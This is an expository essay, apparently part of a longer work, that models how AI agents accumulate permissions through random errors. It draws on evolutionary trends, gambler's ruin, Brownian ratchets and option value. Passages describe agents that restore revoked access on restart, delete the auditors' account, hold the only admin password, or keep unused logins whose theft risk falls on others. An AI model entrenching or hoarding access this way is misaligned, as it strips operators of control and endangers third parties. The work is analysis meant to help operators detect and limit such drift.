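The dispute is over whether the steps are fair, not over the arithmetic of the floor. An operator also has to settle whether an agent's steps are fair, and the result on backbones suggests that there are more than two possible answers. For example, an agent's holdings might stay flat for months and then jump when somebody installs a new tool.

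### Applying McShea's tests to an agent

In 1994 McShea proposed a way to settle it. He distinguished driven trends, in which most lineages tend to change in the same direction wherever they are, from passive trends, in which lineages share no such tendency and a boundary or some other local condition produces the overall change. Individual changes in a passive trend can still have causes. Each of an agent's mistakes may have a good explanation even if gains and losses balance.

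One test of whether a trend is driven is whether the minimum rises. In the simulations that *Evolutionary Trends* uses to explain the test, the average rises in both kinds of trend, but the minimum rises only in the driven kind. If a thousand agents start at zero with e = 0.05, and their operators undo a fifth of the gains and nine-tenths of the losses, the average is 35 units after 1,000 steps and the poorest agent has about 14. If the operators undo nothing, the floor alone raises the average, which takes about 19,000 steps to reach 35, and by then about 18 agents still have nothing.

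A weak drift can fail this test. With reversal chances of 0.49 for gains and 0.51 for losses, about three of the thousand agents would still be at zero after 50,000 steps. An operator who looked only at the minimum would wrongly blame the floor.

The more powerful test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts the increases and decreases. An operator can do this for every lasting change in an agent's log. Away from the floor, a fair walk should give roughly equal numbers of each. The agent with strong drift makes about 40 lasting gains and 5 lasting losses in 1,000 steps, and a fair coin would give a split that uneven less than once in ten million sets of 45 flips. Distinguishing a 51% share of gains from 50% takes far more data, about 10,000 lasting changes for a difference of two standard deviations.

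*Evolutionary Trends* explains that the descendants of a very simple species will probably be more complex than it is, whichever kind of trend is at work. Similarly, an agent at zero can only go up, so the operator learns nothing from its next lasting change. McShea advises counting only pairs in which both ancestor and descendant are above the average, and *Driven progressive evolution of genome sequence complexity in Cyanobacteria* followed this advice. For an agent, the operator could set a threshold well above the floor beforehand and count only the changes that start and finish above it.

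McShea's remaining test compares the shape of the whole distribution with that of a subgroup. A floor skews the fleet's distribution, with many agents near the bottom and a long tail above. If the trend is passive, the descendants of one agent in the tail should not be skewed, because the floor is too far away to affect them. If they are skewed too, the trend is probably driven. An operator could test this by launching a few hundred copies of one well-supplied agent and seeing how their resources spread out.

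This test is less useful for agents than for species, because steady drift in steps of one unit produces an almost symmetrical distribution, with no skew to trace. It would still detect gains that grow with the stock, which also matter. If an agent with many permissions tends to gain more than an agent with few, the distribution across copies would have a long upper tail.

A floor and a drift can also work together. *Quantifying Passive and Driven Large-Scale Evolutionary Trends* (Wang, 2001) divides observed trends into a passive and a driven part, and applies this method to the size of fossil rodents and the shape of muscles in brachiopods, which are shelled sea animals. *Evolutionary Trends* also gives the case of a trend that is driven overall but passive within every lineage. A company might produce the same pattern by starting each new generation of agents with more access than the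 last. The poorest agents within a generation would stay at the floor, but the floor would rise from one generation to the next.

Operators of software agents can rerun history, which palaeontologists cannot do. *Passive and Driven Trends in the Evolution of Complexity* (2011) describes evolving artificial agents in a simulated world twice, first with natural selection and then without it, while holding the other population statistics constant. An operator could likewise replay a log with the same number of mistakes at the same times, but choose the direction of each by coin toss. If the replays accumulate as much as the real agent did, the floor is enough to explain the accumulation.

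### Gambler's ruin

So far, agents have been able to leave the floor. An agent that has lost everything may not be able to, because it needs at least a login and some computing power to make more mistakes. A state that a process can enter but never leave is called an absorbing state.

The standard example is gambler's ruin. A gambler starts with 5 units, bets one unit at a time on a fair game, and stops on reaching either 0 or 100. Because every bet is fair, the gambler's average holding stays at 5. If p is the chance of finishing at 100, then 100p = 5, so p is 5%.

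The length of the game follows from the fact that the average squared distance from the start grows by one per step. The gambler finishes 95 units from the start with a chance of 5% and 5 units from it with a chance of 95%, so the average squared distance at the end is

0.05 × 95² + 0.95 × 5² = 475

and the game lasts 475 steps on average. Most games are far shorter than this, and a few long ones bring the average up.

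If the gambler can instead stay in the game at zero, reaching 100 becomes certain, because the game can no longer end anywhere else. It takes about 10,000 steps on average. The bets are the same as before, but with an exit at zero the gambler had only a 5% chance of reaching 100, and the average game was about one-twentieth as long.

Small asymmetries also matter more when there are exits. With both exits in place, a walk without drift that starts at 5 has a 5% chance of reaching 100. That chance rises to 18% when the reversal chances are 0.49 for gains and 0.51 for losses, and to above 99.99% when they are 0.2 and 0.9.

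### What could be absorbing for an agent

The obvious candidate for an absorbing state at the upper end is control over the agent's own permissions. Until an agent has that control, it can lose an unneeded permission whenever someone notices it. After that, removal may not last, even if the agent has no plan to keep its access. Suppose its start-up routine restores any lost access listed in its saved configuration, and it has mistakenly acquired the right to grant access. If an administrator removes a listed permission, the permission will be back after the next restart. An agent also makes its earlier gains harder to undo if it deletes the account the auditors use or ends up as the only holder of an administrator password.

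Probably none of these states is strictly absorbing. The cloud provider can usually suspend the account, and somebody can turn off the machine. But a state that takes operators a year to reverse is effectively permanent for a project that lasts a month, and mistakes made during that year add to the accumulation.

At the lower end, shutdown may be an absorbing state. An agent that deletes its own login cannot ask for a new one, and an agent that loses too much to be useful may get switched off. Whether the state is absorbing depends on what people do next. If they retire the agent, its random walk ends. If they repair it by restoring the bare minimum and let it carry on, zero is a floor, and an agent that starts with 5 units is certain to reach 100 eventually, unless people also undo its gains.

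Operators might instead shut down any agent that reaches 100 units and start a new one with 5. This caps holdings but does less to limit accumulation below the cap. With a floor at zero and fair steps, average holdings across such a fleet settle at about 33 units, more than six times each agent's starting amount. A lower cap reduces the average roughly in proportion, but the operators then have to replace agents much more often.

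### Survivors

Suppose a million agents start with 5 units each, there is no upper limit, and any agent that reaches zero stops for good. After 10,000 fair steps, about 960,000 have run out. The remaining 40,000 or so hold 125 units each on average, so the average over all million agents is still about 5.

Anyone who looked only at the agents still running would conclude that they had grown 25-fold. The survivors' average also keeps growing. After n steps it is about √(πn/2) units, whatever small number they started with. After a million steps, about 4,000 agents survive, averaging about 1,250 units each.

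The histories of the survivors look biased as well. An agent with 5 units is equally likely to gain or lose at the next step. But among agents that go on to survive for a very long time, about 60% of steps from 5 units are gains, because the agents that lost were more likely to be ruined later. At 50 units the figure is 51%. This distorts McShea's comparison of ancestors with descendants if the operator has kept logs only for agents still in service, so the comparison should include the logs of retired agents.

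Looking only at survivors can also mislead us about the evolution of horses. Many other horses lived between the small earliest known ancestors and today's large horses, and some lineages became smaller. Comparing only the earliest and modern horses makes their evolution look like a steady increase in size. If the dwarf genus *Nannippus* had been the only one to survive, nobody would have thought that horses tended to evolve larger bodies.

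Survivorship can turn into real accumulation if the operators refill the fleet by copying the agents still running. In the example, replacing the 960,000 retired agents with copies of the survivors, permissions included, would raise the average from 5 units to 125. Each agent's mistakes would be as fair as before. The extra 120 million units would come from the people doing the copying, who may well have copied the survivors because those agents seemed to work.

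### The largest holding in a fleet

An average is a poor guide to the agent most likely to cause trouble, which is often the one with the most access. Among a million independent fair walks of 10,000 steps with no floor, about one finishes more than 475 units up. The highest typically finishes at about 486, because a walk that passes 475 can end well above it.

The largest holding grows slowly with the number of agents. It is about 250 units among a hundred agents, 385 among ten thousand and just under 500 among a million. Running each agent for four times as long doubles it exactly. A floor raises the largest holding among a million agents only to about 500 units, because the agents at the top have mostly never been near the floor.

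An agent that errs on one step in ten (e = 0.05) has a spread of about 32 units after 10,000 steps, and the largest holding among a million such agents is about 154. If each agent's errors instead lean 55 to 45 towards either gain or loss, the largest holding among a million agents after 10,000 errors is about 1,470 units. Independence matters more than the error rate. Agents may share errors, perhaps because they run on the same model and meet the same confusing instructions at the same time. Shared errors narrow the gap between the largest holding and the rest, but they also move the whole fleet together, which makes the average unreliable.

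Biologists tend to regard extremes as a distraction. *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists a misleading focus on the leading edge of a spreading group as one way to see a trend where there is only diffusion. An operator would make the same mistake by taking one agent's 486 units as evidence that agents in general tend to accumulate. But unlike a palaeontologist, who is trying to explain the group, an operator may still have to deal with that one agent.

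Since the largest holding depends mainly on the spread, operators can reduce it without changing the average. If they undo nine-tenths of both mistaken gains and mistaken losses, the largest holding among a million agents falls from 486 units to about 154. Baseball offers a similar example, since nobody in the major leagues has batted above 0.400 since 1941. Gould argued that the best averages disappeared because variation shrank as play improved, not because batters got worse.

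## Ratchets in physics and biology

A ratchet is a mechanism that allows random movement in one direction and blocks it in the other. A self-winding watch uses one to wind its spring from the back-and-forth movement of the wearer's arm. Operators who restore an agent's losses but overlook its gains have the same effect, and this asymmetry is an assumption of the drift formula. Physicists had to ask what maintains the asymmetry in a ratchet, because a one-way part fails on its own at the scale of molecules.

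### Feynman's ratchet and pawl

In 1912 the Polish physicist Marian Smoluchowski imagined a ratchet so small that single molecules could turn it, and Richard Feynman later made the idea famous in his lectures. An axle has paddles in a gas at one end and a wheel with slanted teeth at the other. A spring holds a small catch, the pawl, against the teeth. Gas molecules hit the paddles at random from both sides. If the pawl lets the wheel turn only forwards, the axle should turn steadily and could lift a small weight. It would then do work using only the heat of a gas at a single temperature, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids.

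Reimann (2000) explains in *Brownian motors* that the fault lies in the pawl. If a molecule's impact can lift the pawl, so can the pawl's own thermal motion. It occasionally bounces up by itself, and the wheel can then slip backwards.

Feynman compared how often the two things happen. Lifting the pawl over a tooth takes some energy, E. At temperature T, the chance that random motion supplies that much energy at a given moment is proportional to

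exp(−E/kT)

where exp is the exponential function and k is a constant that converts temperature into energy. The wheel moves forward one tooth when the paddles receive the energy E and push the pawl up. It slips back one tooth when the pawl receives the energy E itself. If the gas and the pawl are at the same temperature, the two chances are equal. With E at five times kT, each is about 0.7% per attempt, so the wheel jitters back and forth and on average goes nowhere.

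If a weight hangs on the axle, a forward step must also supply the energy to raise it, according to the formulas in the lecture slides *Maxwell's demon and Feynman's ratchet*. Forward steps then become rarer than backward slips, and the weight sinks.

The device does work if the pawl is colder than the gas. At half the gas's absolute temperature, the pawl has a 0.0045% chance of jumping by itself, and the wheel takes about 148 steps forward for each slip. If the pawl is twice as hot as the gas, the wheel turns backward, with about 12 slips for every forward step. So the shape of the teeth alone doesn't determine whether the wheel turns or in which direction.

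Reimann describes how Kelly, Tellitu and Sestelo built a ratchet from a single molecule, with a paddlewheel and a pawl joined by one chemical bond, and found that it had no preferred direction of rotation at equilibrium. A later team ran a version with two temperatures using 19 optical tweezers, focused laser beams that hold tiny particles. Physics World's *Feynman’s ratchet is built at last using 19 optical tweezers* reports an efficiency below 1%, compared with the 90% that an ideal heat engine could reach between the same temperatures. The pawl and its temperature were partly simulated, so a physicist outside the team called the work an "experimental simulation".

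### Detailed balance

The general rule behind the stationary wheel is detailed balance. A system has detailed balance if, for every pair of states A and B, it moves from A to B exactly as often as it moves from B to A. This is a stronger condition than each state staying equally common over time. Suppose three rooms are joined in a ring by three doors. If ten people a minute go clockwise through each door and none go the other way, the number in each room stays constant, but people circulate. Under detailed balance, equal numbers go each way through each door, so there is no net circulation. A system that has settled down at one temperature, with no energy coming in, must have detailed balance, which rules out any steady turning.

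Uhl and Seifert (2018), in *Force-dependent diffusion coefficient of molecular Brownian ratchets*, give a small model in which the balance can be read off a formula. A chain, such as a strand of DNA, slides at random through a pore in a membrane. On the inner side only, there are molecules that can stick to the chain and are too big to fit through the pore, so they act as the pawl. The chain moves inwards by one site at rate a and back out at rate b. The catch closes on the newest site at rate c and comes off again at rate d. The average speed inwards is

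(ac − bd) / (a + b + c + d)

If nothing pulls on the chain, a and b are equal, say one per second each. With a catch that closes ten times a second and comes off once every ten seconds, the chain moves inwards at 0.82 sites per second. If the catch comes off at the same rate as it closes, ac equals bd and the speed is zero, however high that rate is.

The chain's speed depends on how quickly the catch closes as well as how rarely it fails. If the catch closes and comes off a hundred times more slowly than in the working example, the ratio between the two rates stays the same, but the speed falls from 0.82 to 0.05 sites per second because the chain has usually slid back before the catch closes.

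According to Reimann, directed movement requires an asymmetric system and something that keeps it away from equilibrium. These two conditions are nearly always enough, even if the outside push favours neither direction on average. For example, engineers at the universities of Twente and Patras put a wheel with four vanes in a box of shaken beads. The shaker kept supplying energy, and the wheel turned once the shaking was strong enough. Reimann also warns that the direction of movement is often far from obvious and can flip when a single setting changes.

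### The flashing ratchet

Ethier and Lee (2018), in *The flashing Brownian ratchet and Parrondo's paradox*, describe the flashing ratchet as alternating between free random motion and motion on a sawtooth landscape. It has no pawl, and nothing pushes the particles towards either end.

Suppose the landscape is a row of identical valleys 10 units apart. From the bottom of each valley, a steep slope rises to a peak 2 units to the right, and a gentle slope rises to a peak 8 units to the left. While the landscape is on, particles sit at the bottom of their valleys. When it goes off, they wander freely, equally likely to go either way. If it stays off until the standard deviation of their positions is 4 units, about 31% of the particles end up more than 2 units to the right, past the nearer peak, and about 2% end up more than 8 units to the left, past the farther one. When the landscape comes back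 on, each particle slides to the bottom of whichever valley it is now in. The particles have moved an average of 2.9 units to the right, even though their wandering was unbiased.

The average movement per cycle depends on how long the landscape stays off. If it comes back on when the spread is only half a unit, hardly any particle has reached even the nearer peak. Waiting much longer doesn't help either, since the average movement never exceeds about 3 units.

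The energy comes from the switching. When a slope reappears under a particle that has wandered, whatever turned the landscape on supplies the energy that raises the particle. The particle gives off that energy as heat on its way down. According to *How Fast Dynamics Affect Slow Function in Protein Machines*, this switching takes a constant supply of energy. In living cells, the energy usually comes from splitting ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel.

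Neither phase produces net movement by itself. With the landscape always off, the particles spread without drifting, and with it always on, they stay in their valleys or hop equally often in both directions. The flashing ratchet inspired Parrondo's paradox, in which two fair games become a winning game when a player alternates between them.

An access review can do the same to an agent. Suppose a company grants access in standard packages of 10, 20, 30, 40 permissions and so on. At each review, a manager gives the agent the package of 30 if it holds between 23 and 32 permissions and the package of 40 if it holds between 33 and 42, reasoning that an agent with 33 probably needs the larger one. Between reviews the agent's errors are symmetric, with e = 0.05, and the spread reaches 4 units by the time of each review, which happens every 160 steps. About 27% of reviews then move the agent up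 a package and 3% move it down. On average it gains about 2.4 permissions per review, or about 15 per 1,000 steps. With no reviews it would gain nothing on average. It would also gain nothing with a review after every step, because a single mistake never takes it from 30 to 33. The manager removes extra permissions and restores missing ones with equal care, so the asymmetry comes entirely from where the cut-offs lie.

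### Molecular ratchets and leaky catches

Biologists became interested in ratchets because cells have to move things amid constant jostling. In *What drives the translocation of proteins?*, Simon, Peskin and Oster (1992) proposed that proteins cross membranes by random motion, which chemical differences between the two sides turn into movement in one direction. In *Cellular motions and thermal fluctuations*, Peskin, Odell and Oster (1993) modelled how chemical reactions can produce a pushing force in the same way. Their examples included the bacterium *Listeria*, which propels itself through the cells it infects.

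The top speed of such a ratchet follows from the arithmetic of the fair walk. Let D be the diffusion constant, which measures how fast the chain jiggles: its average squared distance from the start grows by 2D per second. Let δ be the distance between neighbouring catch points. Starting from a closed catch, the chain can't go back, so it wanders until it has moved forward by δ. This takes δ²/2D seconds on average, and the next catch closes behind it. The speed is δ divided by that time:

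top speed = 2D/δ

The speed therefore doubles if the catch points are twice as close together, because random motion covers short distances much faster than long ones.

A real catch sometimes lets go. According to Depperschmidt (2011), the early models already covered both a perfect ratchet, in which the bound molecule always stops the chain from sliding out, and an imperfect one, in which it does so only with some probability. Uhl and Seifert give the speed of the imperfect ratchet, which they credit to the 1993 paper, for a chain with any load on it. Without a load it simplifies to

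speed = 2D / (δ(1 + 2K))

where K is the rate at which the catch lets go divided by the rate at which it closes. The formula assumes that both happen much faster than the chain moves.

If D = 100 square nanometres per second and δ = 10 nanometres, a chain with a perfect catch (K = 0) takes half a second per catch point and moves at 20 nanometres per second. With K = 1, the catch is off half the time, but the speed falls to a third, 6.7 nanometres per second, because a chain that slips back has to cover the lost ground again. After 100 seconds, the chain has moved 2,000 nanometres on average with the perfect catch and 667 with the leaky one. With no catch, its average displacement is still zero, with a standard deviation of 141 nanometres.

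A leaky catch therefore slows the drift without stopping it. Experimenters found K = 0.0012 for *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, a bacterium that takes up DNA from its surroundings, so the drift runs at 99.8% of top speed. Leaks matter more when something pulls the other way. In the same model, the pull that just stops the chain is proportional to ln(1 + 1/K), which is about 6.7 for the bacterium and 0.7 for K = 1, so a ratchet with a better catch can overcome a stronger bias towards loss.

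In yeast, a protein called BiP acts as the ratchet's catch. According to *Channel crossing*, a new protein chain jiggles back and forth in a channel until part of it emerges on the far side, where BiP binds to it and stops it from sliding back. The cell later spends ATP to release BiP. BiP belongs to a family of helper proteins called Hsp70. In the ratchet account, these proteins only capture movements that happen anyway, as *Structural mechanisms of chaperone mediated protein disaggregation* puts it, and don't pull on anything. Whether protein import into mitochondria works this way is unsettled. In a rival account, Hsp70 actively pulls the chain in, which looks more plausible if the chain sticks to the walls of the pore, because a simulated ratchet makes slow progress under those conditions.

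Chemists also learned to distinguish a ratchet from a switch. *Rise of the Molecular Machines* argues that most of the "motor-molecules" of the 1990s and 2000s were switches, because resetting them undid whatever they had done. An agent whose operators reset it to a fixed template before every session is a switch in this sense.

In agents, the counterpart of the spacing δ is how far holdings must rise before the setup saves a new copy of the agent's access. Suppose an agent makes one mistake per step, equally likely to gain or lose one unit, and its setup saves a copy whenever holdings rise 10 units above the last copy. Whenever holdings fall below that copy, somebody restores it. Each new copy takes 110 steps on average, so the agent gains about 900 units in 10,000 steps. If the setup saved a copy after every gain, the agent would gain about 5,000 units, the same as if somebody undid every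 loss immediately. Saving often is good practice because it protects against losing work, but here it also makes the ratchet faster.

### Constructive neutral evolution

In molecular ratchets, the catch is a separate part that is present from the start. In evolution, a gain can itself become the catch, because other parts come to depend on it. The biologist Arlin Stoltzfus set out the idea in *On the Possibility of Constructive Neutral Evolution* (1999). Gray, Lukeš and colleagues (2010) took it up in *Irremediable Complexity?*, where they asked why many of the cell's machines have more parts than their jobs seem to need.

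The process starts with a protein, A, that does a job by itself. Another protein, B, happens to stick to A, which makes no difference at first. Then A acquires a mutation that would have damaged it, but B holds A in shape, so the mutation does no harm and may spread by chance. The cell now needs two proteins for a job that took one, though natural selection never favoured the two-protein version over the original. The pawl in this ratchet is selection against losing B. Cells that lose it die out or leave fewer descendants, so the survivors all have B.

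More such mutations make the dependence harder to undo. Suppose there are ten positions in A's gene where one of the four DNA letters lets A work alone and the other three make it need B. As long as B is there, all four letters work equally well, and if every letter is equally likely to mutate into every other, each position ends up with the letter that lets A work alone a quarter of the time. The chance that all ten have it at once, so that the cell could safely lose B, is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. There are far more ways to depend on B than not to, even though the mutations aren't biased towards complexity. This is compatible with detailed balance, which rules out a perpetual flow once a system has settled, but not a one-time change from a rare arrangement to a common one, such as ink spreading through water.

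Stoltzfus and Gray and colleagues had in mind such things as the spliceosome, the large machine that cuts unwanted stretches out of RNA. It contains well over a hundred proteins, although some stretches of RNA can cut themselves out with no proteins at all. The cleanest experimental case may be a pump in the cell membranes of fungi. Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, found that a ring in this pump has three kinds of protein in fungi and evolved from a ring with two. One gene was duplicated, and each copy then lost a different one of the contacts that the original could make, so the ring needed both copies. The ring became more complex even though its proteins had only lost abilities. The team rebuilt the ancestral proteins and found that putting one historical mutation into each was enough to make the third protein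 necessary.

Dave Speijer (2011), in *Does constructive neutral evolution play an important role in the origin of cellular complexity?*, welcomed constructive neutral evolution as an explanation of isolated oddities. But he argued that as a general theory it can't account for the patterns biologists observe, and that its supporters dismiss explanations based on selection too easily. Another difficulty is that making an extra protein takes energy, so in very large populations selection can remove even slightly wasteful features before anything comes to depend on them.

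### The hydrophobic ratchet

Hochberg, Liu and colleagues (2020) found a version of this ratchet that may affect a large share of all proteins. Most proteins form complexes with others, and biologists usually assume that selection preserves a complex because it does something the separate proteins can't. For many complexes, nobody has found such a function. *A hydrophobic ratchet entrenches molecular complexes* suggests that the ratchet could be another reason they persist.

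The first part of the work was about steroid hormone receptors, the proteins through which hormones such as oestrogen and cortisol control genes. The team inferred the sequences of ancient receptors from those of living animals, then made the ancient proteins in the laboratory and tested them. The patch where two receptors meet is hydrophobic, meaning it repels water, and has stayed so for hundreds of millions of years. Exposing the patch to water made the protein less stable and made it clump, but the patch made no detectable contribution to the receptor's function. The receptors seem to stay in pairs because they are no longer stable apart.

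Mutations tend to introduce oily amino acids more often than a protein surface in contact with water can tolerate. Selection removes them from an exposed surface. Once a partner protein covers the surface, they do no harm and build up until the protein can't do without its partner. Hochberg and colleagues examined a database of hundreds of families of protein complexes and found signs of this long-term build-up in most of them.

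Those signs are better evidence that complexes are entrenched than that they are useless. A complex that selection preserves because it is useful also keeps its joining surface covered, so oily building blocks will collect there too. The database therefore suggests that most complexes would be hard to take apart, but it doesn't show how many were beneficial when they formed. The laboratory result is more direct, but it concerns one family of proteins, and "no detectable contribution" means none in the team's tests. An advantage too small to measure in a laboratory can still matter over millions of generations. The ratchet also doesn't explain why the two proteins first bound to each other.

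This ratchet is an imperfect model of an agent that makes random errors, because its mutations are biased towards oily amino acids. The build-up comes from that bias together with the cover that the partner provides. The fungal pump is closer to an agent with unbiased errors, because ordinary damage to two copies of a gene was enough to cause the build-up.

### What holds an agent's gains in place

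In an agent, the catch is whatever stores its gains between steps, such as a saved configuration, a list of permissions or a file of notes. The agent's errors can loosen the catch if they also reach this store. When gains and losses are equally frequent, Uhl and Seifert's formula shows that the drift is proportional to the rate at which gains enter the store minus the rate at which they drop out of it. If random errors erase stored gains as often as new ones arrive, the average does not change, just as a ratchet wheel does not turn on average when its pawl is as hot as the gas.

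The second law guarantees that Feynman's wheel turns backward as often as forward when the wheel and pawl are at the same temperature. No law guarantees that an agent's gains and losses balance, because neither the agent nor the company around it is a closed system at equilibrium. Data centres supply electricity, engineers repair what breaks, and software makes backups every night. A nightly backup works like a cold pawl because it rarely fails. It copies mistaken gains along with everything else and makes mistaken deletions easy to reverse.

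Which way the agent drifts depends on what this work is used for. A company could put the same effort into removing access, and the ratchet would then run the other way, as Feynman's wheel does when the pawl is hot. Keeping a permission that lapses after 90 days takes the work of renewing it, whereas a permission with no expiry date stays until somebody does the work of removing it. If a script renews every permission automatically, the first kind also stays until somebody removes it.

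Other things can also come to depend on a mistaken gain, as happens in proteins. Suppose that each week there is a 2% chance that some scheduled job starts to rely on a permission the agent should never have had. Jobs would then rely on 8% of such permissions after four weeks and 65% after a year. If an audit removes one of these permissions, the job breaks, so somebody is likely to put the permission back. The chance of undoing a mistaken gain, r_G, therefore falls as the gain ages, even if the auditors stay equally careful.

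## Option value and the keeping of unneeded resources

A mistaken gain can last because nobody notices it, because other things come to depend on it, or because its holder considers giving it up and correctly decides to keep it. An agent that decides sensibly about each unneeded resource, one at a time, can end up holding dozens of things it almost never uses.

### Keep or drop

Suppose an agent has obtained a login to a database by mistake. Keeping the login causes a loss of 1 unit per period, perhaps from the work of renewing it. Each period, there is a 2% chance that the agent will need the login for a task. If the agent has given it up by then, getting it back causes a loss of 200 units, because somebody has to approve a new request while the task waits.

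Keeping the login costs 1 this period. Dropping it has an expected cost of 0.02 × 200 = 4, so the agent should keep it. In general, keeping is right whenever

h < pC

where h is the holding cost per period, p is the chance of needing the item in a period and C is the cost of getting it back. At these prices, it pays to keep anything that the agent expects to need more than once in 200 periods.

An agent with 50 such logins needs about one of them per period on average, so about 49 go unused, and in 36% of periods it uses none. The agent is calculating correctly when it keeps them all, though an auditor might call this hoarding, because holding all 50 costs it 50 per period and dropping them all would cost it 200 on average.

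If the agent didn't have the login, then by the same calculation it should not fetch one yet. Fetching it now costs 200 plus 1 per period from then on, whereas waiting costs nothing until a task needs the login, and 200 then. So the login is worth keeping but not worth fetching in advance, and what the agent holds depends on what it happened to hold before, which economists call hysteresis.

As a result, the agent never drops a mistaken gain of this kind, but it repairs a mistaken loss when a task requires the missing item. That takes 50 periods on average if the chance of needing the item is 2% per period, and less for things the agent uses often. If each step is one period and e = 0.05, after 1,000 steps the agent has about 50 items too many and is missing about 2.5 that it should have.

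### Quasi-option value

Economists first worked out the value of waiting before an irreversible step by studying decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much people will value the land in its natural state. The French economist Claude Henry independently published the same idea that year.

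Suppose planners could dam a valley. This year, the dam would be worth 1 million more than the untouched valley. By next year they will know whether the dam is worth 10 million more than the valley or 10 million less, and the two are equally likely. Building now has an expected value of 1 million, because the second year averages out to zero. Waiting has an expected value of 5 million, because the planners can then build only if the news is good and have an even chance of gaining 10 million, so they should wait.

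The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. In the valley, the quasi-option value is the full 5 million, because planners would gain nothing by waiting if they learned nothing. If they could remove the dam for free, they should build at once and take it down if they later learned it was a mistake.

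Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that most business investment is also largely irreversible and that firms can usually delay it. He and Avinash Dixit developed the argument in a 1994 book, *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm should wait until a project's value exceeds its cost by enough to cover the value of the option to wait, which the firm loses by investing. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how this relates to the older idea of quasi-option value, and Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, worked out the exact relation. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if the land is preserved, and the Dixit–Pindyck value is the net value of preserving it. In the valley, the Dixit–Pindyck value is 4 million, since waiting means giving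 up the 1 million from building at once.

The step that is hard to undo is usually taking something on for a firm, but giving something up for the agent with the login. If the agent keeps the login, it can still drop it later, but if it drops the login, it may struggle to get it back. The reasoning that makes a firm slow to build therefore also makes an agent slow to give up access. An agent might accept a permission because it can hand it back, then keep it because it might not get it again. Each decision is reasonable, but together they turn a temporary convenience into a lasting gain.

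The agent should stop waiting once it has learned enough about whether it will need the login. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that it will need the login in 2% of periods or never. Each period without a need makes "never" more likely, and after 55 such periods the probability of the 2% case has fallen from 50% to just under 25%. The expected loss from dropping the login is then just under 1, so the agent should drop it. This works only if the agent remembers how long the login has gone unused. An agent that begins each session with no record of past use, and whose sessions are shorter than 55 periods, will never reach that point.

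### Costs borne by others

The agent's comparison of 1 with 4 leaves out harm to other people. If a thief stole the unused login, the people whose records are in the database would suffer most of the harm. If their expected loss from this risk is 5 per period, the total burden of keeping the login is 6, which is more than 4. The group would be better off if the agent dropped the login, but the agent keeps it because its own share of the burden is still only 1. With 50 such logins, the agent saves 150 per period, the others lose 250, and the group loses 100 overall.

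| Cost of getting the item back | Expected cost of dropping it, per period | Best for the keeper, who pays 1 | Best for the group, which pays 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | Drop | Drop |
| 200 | 4 | Keep | Drop |
| 400 | 8 | Keep | Keep |

The keeper and the group disagree whenever getting the item back costs between 50 and 300. Environmental economists know this problem well. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* finds that private owners who control an investment invest more than is best for society, because some of the cost falls on the environment.

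The textbook remedy is to charge the keeper the missing 5. For an AI agent, a "cost" is anything that its instructions, budget or training lead it to take into account. An agent told to finish tasks quickly will count the delay caused by a missing login, but it may not count the risk of theft unless instructed to. That risk is hard to estimate because most unused logins never cause harm.

### When giving up is easy to reverse

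Lowering the cost of getting things back works without anyone having to estimate the risk. If getting the login back costs 10, dropping it costs 0.2 per period on average, so the agent should drop it. The agent should also drop it at any other recovery cost below 50. If access is free and instant, the agent should hold only what it is using, about one login out of the 50.

Quasi-option value disappears when anyone can freely undo a decision, because there is no reason to wait for information. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* notes that reversible investment is the only kind for which economists have suggested that the ordinary rule of going ahead if expected benefits exceed costs gives the right timing.

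An agent that can easily recover a resource has a reason to hand it back, which raises r_G, the chance in the drift formula that a mistaken gain is undone. A company could make recovery easy by granting access on request for an hour at a time. Easy approval might lead to more mistaken requests, but the access from each would last only an hour.

### Keeping things without wanting power

The keep-or-drop rule lowers r_G even though it only compares the drawbacks of keeping one item with those of dropping it, regardless of how much the agent has. An agent that follows the rule may hold 50 unneeded logins without wanting another.

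Operators could test for the difference by offering the agent a login it doesn't have, at a price of 200 and with a 2% chance of need. An agent that follows the rule should decline, whereas one that wants access for its own sake might accept. Operators could also cut the cost of recovery to 10, after which the first agent should start handing logins back and the second should not. These tests aren't conclusive, because an agent that keeps its logins after the cut may not know about it.

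### Where a random mover spends its time

An agent that doesn't weigh costs at all can still spend most of its time in situations where it has many options. We can draw the agent's possible situations as points in an undirected graph, with a line between two points if a single mistake can take the agent from either one to the other. At each step, the agent follows one of the lines at its current point, each with equal chance. If it can get from any point to any other, its long-run share of time at each point is proportional to the number of lines there.

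Let D be the sum, over all points, of the number of lines at each point. Suppose the agent spends a share d/D of its time at each point with d lines, and takes each of those lines with chance 1/d. It then travels along each line in each direction on 1/D of all steps, so arrivals match departures at every point and the shares stay the same. Because traffic is equal in both directions on every line, the walk has detailed balance and there is no net flow.

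Suppose ten situations with little access form a ring, each joined to its two neighbours, and ten situations with broad access are each joined to the other nine. One extra line connects the two groups. D is then 20 + 90 + 2 = 112, and the agent spends 91/112, or 81%, of its time with broad access. It crosses the connecting line once every 112 steps on average in each direction. It takes an average of 91 steps to cross back from the broad group, where it has many other moves available, and 21 to cross back from the narrow group.

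An operator can use this result to estimate where such an agent will probably be, but it doesn't imply that the agent's access will keep growing. An agent that starts in the narrow group tends to gain access at first, and then its average access levels off. The result also depends on the agent being able to move both ways along every line. If it could cross into the broad group but not back, it would end up there permanently.

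The equal choice among lines also matters because it may make gains more frequent than losses. Suppose there are 100 permissions, the agent has three, and each mistake switches one of the 100 on or off at random. Its first mistake then has a 97% chance of being a gain. After 50 mistakes it has about 33 permissions on average, and in the long run about 50. Every situation here has exactly 100 lines, so in the long run the agent spends equal time in each. It averages about 50 permissions because there are far more ways to hold 50 than to hold three.

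### The power-seeking theorems

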